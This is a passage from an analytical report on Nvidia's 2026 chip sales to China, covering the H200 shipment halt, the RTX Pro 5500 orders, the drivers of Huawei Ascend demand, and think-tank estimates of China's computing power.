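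Nvidia could also sell Chinese internet companies products that need no American licence. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered three million or more RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. The cards had a list price of about $11,700 each, less than half the price of an H200.

American controls cover a chip if it exceeds certain limits on performance. Nvidia lists four relevant measures:

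- total processing performance;
- performance density, which relates that score to the size of the chip;
- the bandwidth of the links to other chips;
- memory bandwidth.

US export controls can apply to chips that Nvidia sells for games or workstations. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has needed a licence for export to China since October 2023. Reuters described the RTX Pro 5500 as compliant with the rules. Nvidia confirmed in August, without naming models, that it could still ship uncontrolled gaming and workstation products to China.

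The internet companies presumably wanted to install the cards in servers and run AI models on them, since they would not need three million for their employees' desktops. Each card is less powerful than an H200, but a company can use many of them to answer separate requests, and it can keep writing its software in CUDA. Continued use of CUDA would preserve some of the developer base that Huang wanted to protect. The cards are also not subject to the testing requirement and the special conditions of the H200 licences.

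Buyers still needed Beijing to tolerate the purchase, and in 2025 officials had stopped orders for a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D. Officials had a stronger reason to object to three million of these cards than to a few thousand H200s for training, because the purchase would be much larger and would compete directly with Chinese chips for inference, which Beijing wanted to reserve for domestic suppliers.

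Nvidia's results show no sign of large deliveries before the end of October. Nvidia includes workstation products in its Edge Computing division, whose revenue rose from $7.2 billion in the quarter to July to $8.2 billion in the next. If the whole increase had come from RTX Pro 5500s at list price, it would represent about 86,000 cards, less than 3 percent of the order. Nvidia might count cards for servers as data-centre products instead, but its forecast for the quarter ending in late January 2027 assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, so in that case it was not counting on delivering the cards by then.

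The order is therefore better evidence of demand from Chinese companies than of Nvidia's future revenue. It was worth over $35 billion, more than four times the Edge Computing division's latest quarterly revenue. Nvidia could hardly have supplied that many cards at once, even with Beijing's full support.

### The halt of 17 November

Kress, by then interim chief executive as well as finance chief, announced the end of H200 shipments on 17 November, on a call with analysts about the October quarter. After giving the figure of $2.4 billion, she said that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China", according to AsiaOne. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Her statement covered only licensed Hopper products, so it did not rule out deliveries of the RTX Pro 5500.

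Huang had resigned the week before the announcement, facing allegations of extramarital affairs with an alleged Chinese spy and two Nvidia employees, AsiaOne reported. *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), a newsletter that summarised a notice Nvidia filed in December, reported that the board had opened an independent investigation on 8 November into his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, and into whether anyone had broken export rules. On 18 November, Euronews' *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang’s return as CEO* (2026) reported that he would not return as CEO.

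The board also set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Caixin judged the new management noticeably more cautious about China. Harvey Jones, the first person to chair Nvidia's board, came closest to giving an official reason for the halt. He said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The remark could refer to Washington, Beijing or both.

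Several explanations for the halt are plausible:

About 600,000 H200s were already waiting in Hong Kong, so Nvidia had little reason to send more until Chinese officials approved those. This would explain a pause even if Huang had stayed.

Low margins alone are unlikely to have caused the halt. The tariff made H200 sales to China less profitable than Nvidia's other business, but Kress had already told analysts this in August, and Nvidia went on to sell $2.4 billion worth of the chips.

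A board investigating possible export violations has good legal and political reasons to suspend the company's most sensitive exports, even properly licensed ones. CBS News noted that the revelations about Huang had brought heavier scrutiny of Nvidia's sales to China. Those sales were worth about 2 percent of revenue, a small loss for a company trying to regain the confidence of regulators and Congress.

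The third explanation best fits the timing of the announcement, though Kress did not say when the shipments had stopped. If the last shipment left in October, before the investigation began, the stock in Hong Kong would be the likelier reason. A change in American rules is the least likely explanation, since the rule of 16 November did not change the January policy on direct sales.

### 89,000 chips sold and 600,000 in storage

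Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales is equivalent to about 89,000 H200s, while the 600,000 in Hong Kong are worth $16.2 billion. Nvidia's accounts don't show who owns the Hong Kong chips, but they help rule out some explanations for the gap.

A discount does not explain the gap, because $2.4 billion for all 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, probably less than Nvidia spent to make them. Kress described the sales as less profitable than average, not as loss-making.

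Nvidia also could not have recorded most of the sales in another quarter. It could have recorded sales of at most 33,000 chips in the quarter to July. Sales after 25 October would count toward the quarter ending in January 2027. When Nvidia issued its forecast on 17 November, it would have known about any sales in the first three weeks of that quarter, but Kress told analysts that the forecast included no licensed Hopper products.

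Chinese customers might have paid in advance for chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold. Such payments would appear as a liability on its balance sheet. Between January and July, the category that would normally include short-term customer deposits grew by $5.6 billion, from $21.4 billion to $27.0 billion. Even if the entire increase came from Chinese buyers paying the full price, it would have covered only about 208,000 H200s. The category also includes many unrelated debts, so the number of chips paid for in advance was probably far lower. These figures do not cover payments after July, when most of the chips seem to have moved to Hong Kong.

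Nvidia might also have sold the chips to server makers outside China. It assigns revenue to countries by where the direct customer is headquartered, which can differ from where the goods end up. According to Second Order by TKN, citing the Taipei Times, customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $30.3 billion of revenue in the October quarter. That group would include a Taiwanese company that bought H200s to build servers for ByteDance. But Kress described the $2.4 billion as the value of licensed products sold to China, which should include chips that reached Chinese buyers through a server maker. If the figure left those chips out, the missing $13.8 billion would be almost half of Nvidia's sales to Taiwanese customers, who also assemble its newer systems for the rest of the world. Some of the chips may have taken this route, but probably not most.

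The simplest explanation is that Nvidia still owned most of the stock. At the same rough cost of $6,750 each, 600,000 H200s would account for about $4 billion of the $31.6 billion inventory Nvidia held in July. Nvidia also started with about 600,000 ordinary H200s, since about 100,000 of the 700,000 chips it had in stock at the end of 2025 were GH200s. The match could be a coincidence, because Nvidia may have since made more and sold some elsewhere, but it does show that the chips in Hong Kong need not have come from new production.

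The main objection is that Nvidia would have had to pay an American duty of up to $4 billion on chips it had not sold. A company would take that risk only if it was confident that Beijing would soon approve large imports. The July permissions might have given Nvidia that confidence, but they covered fewer than 200,000 chips. The objection would not apply if the figure of 600,000 from Reuters' two sources was too high.

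If Nvidia did own the chips, it apparently did not expect to lose their whole value. Writing off $4 billion of inventory in the quarter to January would reduce its gross margin by about three percentage points. But in November, after ending the shipments, Nvidia forecast a margin of 71 to 72 percent for that quarter, the same range Kress had predicted in August because of rising memory prices. Accounting rules do not require a write-down if a company expects to sell its inventory for more than it cost. Even with the duty included, each H200 would have cost Nvidia only about $13,500, so it could sell the chips outside China at a steep discount and still make money.

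Nvidia's next quarterly report should update its account of H200 shipments and inventory charges, but it is late. The company missed the filing deadline because of weaknesses in its internal financial controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). In a 4 December notice, summarised by Second Order by TKN, Nvidia disclosed that senior managers had failed to report relationships covered by its conflict-of-interest policy. It also withdrew the conclusions about its financial controls that it had given in its last annual report and the two quarterly reports that followed.

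Nvidia said the weaknesses had not caused it to misstate its past accounts, so the revenue figures in the table remain unchanged for now. It is also checking whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with American rules, and whether they affect its accounts. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the review could include chips meant for China, though it may concern other products.

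## How much of Huawei's demand came from Beijing's pressure

Huawei's orders grew while Beijing was keeping the H200 out of China, and some press accounts connected the two. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* linked the $12 billion forecast to the stalled Nvidia shipments. But American controls had already removed better chips from the Chinese market, Huawei's product had improved since the year before, and computing power was scarce everywhere. Any of these could have increased Huawei's orders without pressure from Beijing.

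If Beijing's pressure caused the orders, companies would have ordered much less from Huawei had Beijing let them buy H200s freely from January. This can't be tested directly, but different causes would have led to different patterns in when companies ordered, which companies ordered and what they wanted the chips for.

| Cause | When orders should rise | Who should order | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
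| American controls | After each tightening, such as April 2025 | Former Nvidia customers | Mostly training, which needs the fastest chips |
| Beijing's pressure | Soon after official instructions, with a fall when officials relax them | State-funded projects and the companies that officials summoned | Work that officials reserve for domestic chips |
| A better Huawei chip | After customers have tested it | Private companies that avoided older Ascends | Jobs the new chip does well |
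| General shortage | As use of AI grows, whatever the policy | Everyone, including small companies | Mostly inference, on any make of chip |

### American controls

Without American controls, Chinese companies could have bought Blackwell chips and would have had little reason to choose between the H200 and the Ascend. But the controls explain the timing of Huawei's orders less well. ByteDance ran short of computing power after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, yet it bought almost no Ascend chips that year. Sigrid Wang of the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research said Nvidia still had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and estimated that data centres abroad supply about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). Companies that lost access to one Nvidia chip seem to have first looked for another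 or rented computing power.

The large orders for Ascend came in early 2026, when Washington was loosening its export controls. They were mostly for the 950PR, which is poor at training, the work those controls hinder most. The loss of the H20 is more consistent with these orders, since that chip was mainly useful for inference.

Jensen Huang nevertheless told CNBC in May that American controls had pushed Chinese AI companies towards domestic suppliers and that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026). By then Washington had cleared about ten Chinese buyers for the H200, but Beijing had not let any of them import it.

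The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips may be a better test of whether American controls drive demand for Huawei's Ascend chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said reduced access to computing power could delay a future generation of its Hunyuan model. Kok and colleagues reported that bankers had paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. If American controls do drive demand for Ascend, Huawei should receive many new orders in the months after the rule, though too late to add to its 2026 revenue.

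### Beijing's pressure

Beijing was pressing companies to buy domestic chips well before it stopped the H200. It blocked the H20 from around August 2025 and that autumn ordered state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. Huawei still struggled to sell the 910C to large private companies, so pressure alone was evidently not enough to make them buy a chip they disliked.

The customs order of January 2026 also came too late to have started the growth in demand for Huawei's chips. In December, the press had already reported that ByteDance planned to spend $5.6 billion on Ascend chips, more than the $4.5 billion by which Huawei expected its total AI chip revenue to rise in 2026. ByteDance was under official pressure when it made the plan, though, because Beijing had blocked the H20 and was discussing a quota of domestic chips for H200 buyers.

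Beijing relaxed its restrictions in July, yet the 910C had sold out by late August and Huawei kept raising its prices. This suggests that Beijing's pressure was not sustaining demand, but the evidence is weak because only about 20,000 H200s had reached ByteDance and Tencent by then.

The buyers' identities also do not show how much of the demand came from Beijing's pressure. Officials summoned Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in December, and the same three companies placed the bulk orders in the spring. They are also among the largest Chinese buyers of any AI chip, so they would probably have been Huawei's largest customers anyway. Beijing's influence is clearest in state-funded data centres, which had no legal choice, but no press account gives their share of the $12 billion.

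Pressure may have worked less directly on private companies. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that Beijing's ambiguity "sustains demand uncertainty that keeps domestic producers like Huawei growing". It compared the H200 stop to China's fertiliser controls of 2021, when officials used customs inspections instead of a published ban and could adjust them from week to week. A company that cannot tell whether its Nvidia chips will arrive has good reason to order some of Huawei's Ascend chips as insurance. ByteDance's plans fit this account, since it wanted both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

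### A better Huawei chip

The pattern of orders fits the arrival of the 950PR most closely. Customers received samples in January, reported good test results by late March and placed large orders in April. Capacity's *Huawei AI chip gains orders from ByteDance and Alibaba* (2026) called the interest from private companies a notable shift. Companies wanted the chip for inference, the work Huawei had designed it for, months before Beijing reportedly decided to reserve inference for Chinese processors.

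A better product explains only part of the demand for Huawei's chips. ByteDance made its plan before the samples went out, perhaps relying on Huawei's published specifications. The older 910C also sold out. Companies with a choice still wanted Nvidia, as the October orders for three million RTX Pro 5500 cards showed. The 950PR made Ascend good enough to buy in large numbers, but Liang wrote in August that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200.

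### A general shortage

A shortage would explain why even the 910C sold out, and why Cambricon, Iluvatar and MetaX could raise their prices along with Huawei. The shortage extended beyond China, since Nvidia could not meet demand from its other customers either. Benjamin Ho of Maybank told Kok and colleagues that by late November SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. DeepSeek had to wait even though it had adapted its V4 model to Huawei's hardware.

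Ho thought start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax were the most exposed, because they would have to rent computing power from larger rivals. Companies of that size played little part in the January meetings that the press described, and their need for chips came from their own growth.

The American and Chinese governments both contributed to the shortage. American controls limited China's access to chips and to the tools and memory it needed to make its own. Beijing held up about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong that would have eased the shortage for many of the companies competing for Ascends.

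Growing use of AI and the arrival of the 950PR explain most of what is known about Huawei's orders. Beijing's pressure decided purchases in state-funded projects and probably made private companies order earlier, and more, than they otherwise would have. The public evidence does not support an exact percentage for the share of demand due to that pressure, because nobody has published Huawei's orders by customer and date.

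### The same chips in dollars and in computing power

Allowing even modest purchases of Nvidia chips looks like a serious threat to Huawei when measured in money. The table shows the value of different quantities of H200s at $27,000 each. The last column compares their computing speed with Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, equal to about 880,000 H200s.

| Quantity of H200s | Value | Share of Huawei's $12 billion | Share of Huawei's computing power |
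|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000, delivered by August | $0.54 billion | 4.5% | 2% |
| 200,000, the upper figure reported in July | $5.4 billion | 45% | 23% |
| 2,000,000, reportedly ordered in December | $54 billion | 450% | 227% |

The orders for two million chips were worth four and a half times Huawei's forecast. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gave a similar estimate, putting unconstrained Chinese demand at $40 billion to $50 billion, enough to buy 1.5 to 1.9 million H200s at the same price.

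Each share of Huawei's revenue in the table is about twice the matching share of its computing power, because Nvidia charges more for the same calculating speed. Huawei's $12 billion in revenue, divided by its 880,000 H200 equivalents of computing power, is about $13,600 per equivalent, half of Nvidia's price. This figure is rough because Epoch AI's total includes chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud.

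Khan and colleagues reached the opposite result in December 2025. They estimated that the H200 offered 16 percent more computing speed and 32 percent more memory bandwidth per dollar than the 910C. The H200 is about 32 percent faster, so their estimate implies that it cost only about 14 percent more. At the prices Reuters later reported, $27,000 for the H200 and 90,000 yuan (about $13,000) for the 910C, the H200 cost about twice as much. Which chip is the better bargain therefore depends heavily on the prices used.

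Even an accurate price doesn't reflect every difference between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's. Huawei's systems use more electricity for the same work, and its software wastes more of the chips' speed. A company that needs to train a large model may get little use from a cheap 950PR. Huawei's revenue can also grow without it selling more computing power, as when it raised the price of the 950PR by about a third.

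### What the research institutes measured

Several institutes have estimated how H200 exports would affect China's supply of computing power. CNAS started from the January rule, which caps sales to China at 50 percent of the number sold to American customers. It assumed that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 percent of them to American customers, so China could buy 850,000. Including AMD's chips raised the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s.

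CNAS averaged two earlier estimates of Chinese production in 2026 to get 390,000 H200-equivalents. At that level, exports at the cap would supply China with more than twice as much computing power as its own factories. Epoch AI later estimated 880,000 for Huawei alone, which would roughly match exports at the cap.

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a 2026 brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that exports at the cap would increase China's total processing power by over 250 percent compared with its projected 2026 baseline. A gain of that size from 890,000 chips implies a baseline equivalent to only about 350,000 H200s. If Huawei and its domestic rivals instead produce the equivalent of 1.1 million H200s, the gain would be about 80 percent.

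IAPS also calculated that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s, and that 280,000 would match Colossus 2, a data centre owned by the American company xAI, as it stood in March 2026. The August deliveries of about 10,000 chips per company were far below either number.

In March 2026, the Institute for Progress examined whether H200 production for China would take chips from American customers, and estimated that the January rule could allow up to one million exports. Its earlier study, by Khan and colleagues, compared the computing power that the United States and China would gain from chips made in 2026. With no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and how widely American companies used 4-bit arithmetic.

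Other institutes compared production directly. The Carnegie Endowment expected American companies to produce at least fifty times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones in 2026. In a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire deliberately used a high figure for Huawei, two million chips in 2026, and still put its output at 4 percent of Nvidia's. David Feith, arguing for export controls in a 2026 Hudson Institute publication, cited a range of 62,000 to 160,000 chips for Huawei and 6.89 million for the United States, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI's estimate works out at about 350,000 B300s at 8-bit speed, which is about twice the top of Feith's range but 5 percent of the American figure.

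Huawei's orders depend more on Chinese demand than on American output. A producer with 5 percent of American capacity could still have unsold chips if its customers preferred a rival's and could get them. But the low estimates of Huawei's output suggest that it could sell everything it made even with Nvidia in the market.

### If Huawei had already sold everything it could make

If Beijing had admitted 200,000 H200s at the start of 2026, Huawei's Ascend output would have been the same, because wafers and memory limited it. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered two million H200s, so 1.8 million orders would have remained unfilled, equal to about two years of Huawei's production. Those companies would still have needed chips, so Huawei could have sold just as many Ascends, though its customers might have waited less and paid less. On this view, Beijing's halt mainly affected prices and waiting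 lists and had little effect on Huawei's 2026 revenue.

Beijing's pressure could have added at most roughly 23.6 billion yuan, or about $3.5 billion, to Huawei's revenue through higher prices. That is how much more the 950PRs and 910Cs Huawei was likely to make were worth at September prices than at those of early 2026. If H200 imports had prevented the entire increase, Huawei would still have earned roughly the $12 billion it forecast, which matches the earlier prices. Part of the increase came from memory costs, which H200 imports would not have reduced.

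Huawei would have faced stronger competition if China had imported more H200s. Chinese buyers could not realistically have obtained two million in 2026, because CNAS estimates that the American cap allows only 850,000. At $27,000 each, those 850,000 chips would have cost $23 billion, almost twice Huawei's forecast. Even then, 1.15 million of the two million H200 orders would have gone unfilled, which is more than Huawei's output of 880,000 H200-equivalents.

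The scarcity argument depends on the two million being real demand. The Financial Times' sources spoke of more than one million orders. If the true number was close to that, 850,000 imports would have met most of it, and some companies might have cancelled their Ascend orders to avoid moving their software. ByteDance's plans suggest that it wanted both chips, but it made those plans while officials were pressing companies to buy domestic ones. The argument is convincing for the 200,000 H200s that Beijing considered in July, but less certain for imports at the full American cap.

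### Factories and software after 2026

A defender of the steering explanation could accept all this and argue that steering will have its effects after 2026. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to earn the money back. Huawei and SMIC can invest more confidently if they know that Beijing will not suddenly let Nvidia take their customers. Wang and Delach reviewed Chinese commentators who similarly argued that the domestic industry needed a large market and user feedback at this stage of its development.

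The assured demand from Beijing's restrictions could matter much more to Huawei as its output grows beyond 2026 levels. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make about 2.75 times as many Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first, according to Khan and colleagues. If production keeps rising quickly, Huawei will eventually fill its backlog of orders and have to win over companies that would rather buy Nvidia.

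Software adds to the effect because a company that moves its service to Ascend has to rewrite and test its programs once, and its next order of Ascend chips does not require the same work. Its engineers also find faults that Huawei can fix for other customers. Huawei wants Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). It cannot achieve this without many customers running many kinds of model.

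Khan and colleagues considered a version of this reply. If H200s were freely available, Huawei's chips might go mainly to government bodies and infrastructure companies, whose engineers are less able than DeepSeek's to improve Huawei's software. A complete American ban could lead Beijing to send the chips to the best AI developers instead. Khan and colleagues found this plausible but doubted it would change much, because Beijing had already made DeepSeek work with Huawei. They also argued that better software is of little use to Huawei if it cannot make enough chips.

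Money for factories comes from the government as well as from customers. Wang and Delach put Chinese subsidies for the domestic chip industry at up to $70 billion, almost six times Huawei's AI chip forecast for 2026. A government willing to spend that much could build factories even if some buyers chose the H200, but American controls would still keep EUV machines out of China.

The software argument is stronger, because subsidies cannot replace years of use by demanding customers. V4 running on Ascend is early evidence for it, but it is too soon to know whether companies that have moved will stay. Li (2026), in *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI*, read Beijing's July decision as a sign of how much Chinese developers still depended on Nvidia's software.

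### Whether American exports weaken Huawei

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that selling American chips in China would hurt Huawei. When Washington agreed to license the H20 in July 2025, he said the United States was not selling its "latest and greatest chips" but could "deprive Huawei" of part of the market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). He backed the H200 decision for the same reason. A Chinese company that buys from Nvidia leaves Huawei with less money for research and keeps its own programmers on CUDA.

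Trump announced the H200 decision on Monday 8 December, and by Friday Sacks had lost his confidence in it. He said that China had worked out the American strategy and was rejecting the chips, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). A copy of the story on Advisor Perspectives (2025) quotes him as saying he thought the Chinese wanted "semiconductor independence". The strategy depended on Beijing's consent, and Beijing had good reason to refuse if it agreed with Sacks about the effect on Huawei.

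Huang has made the case for longer and more broadly. In April 2026 he warned that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek moved to Huawei's chips, and six days later DeepSeek announced that V4 would support them, the South China Morning Post reported. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December, he argued that restrictions on American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected home market where it could grow and set standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G", he said, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

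Huawei has a protected market, but since January 2026 Beijing has done at least as much as Washington to protect it. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia disclosed in August that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell all the H200s it had licences for. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has a commercial interest in those sales. His argument about software habits deserves more weight than his argument about revenue, because during a shortage Huawei does not necessarily lose a sale when ByteDance buys an H200.

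Supporters of export controls base their case on that shortage. Khan and colleagues argued that H200s would add to China's computing power without replacing domestic chips, and that Beijing would keep creating artificial demand for domestic ones whatever Washington did. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July that the United States "should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China". Senators from both parties took a similar view when Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security.

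Beijing protected domestic chips even more than those who predicted it would had expected. Both sides of the American debate had assumed large H200 sales in their predictions, but Beijing's restrictions kept sales small, so exports added far less to China's computing power in 2026 than the institutes had feared.

Chinese commentators disagree about whether to buy H200s. Wang and Delach found that supporters argue a lack of computing power is the main thing holding back Chinese AI. Opponents fear that imports would crowd out domestic chips just as they need customers, much as Sacks had hoped. The analysts Feng quoted in July saw limited imports as a compromise. Sigrid Wang told Kok and colleagues in November that Chinese chipmakers would have "a huge gap to fill" if Nvidia stopped supplying the H20 and H200 altogether.
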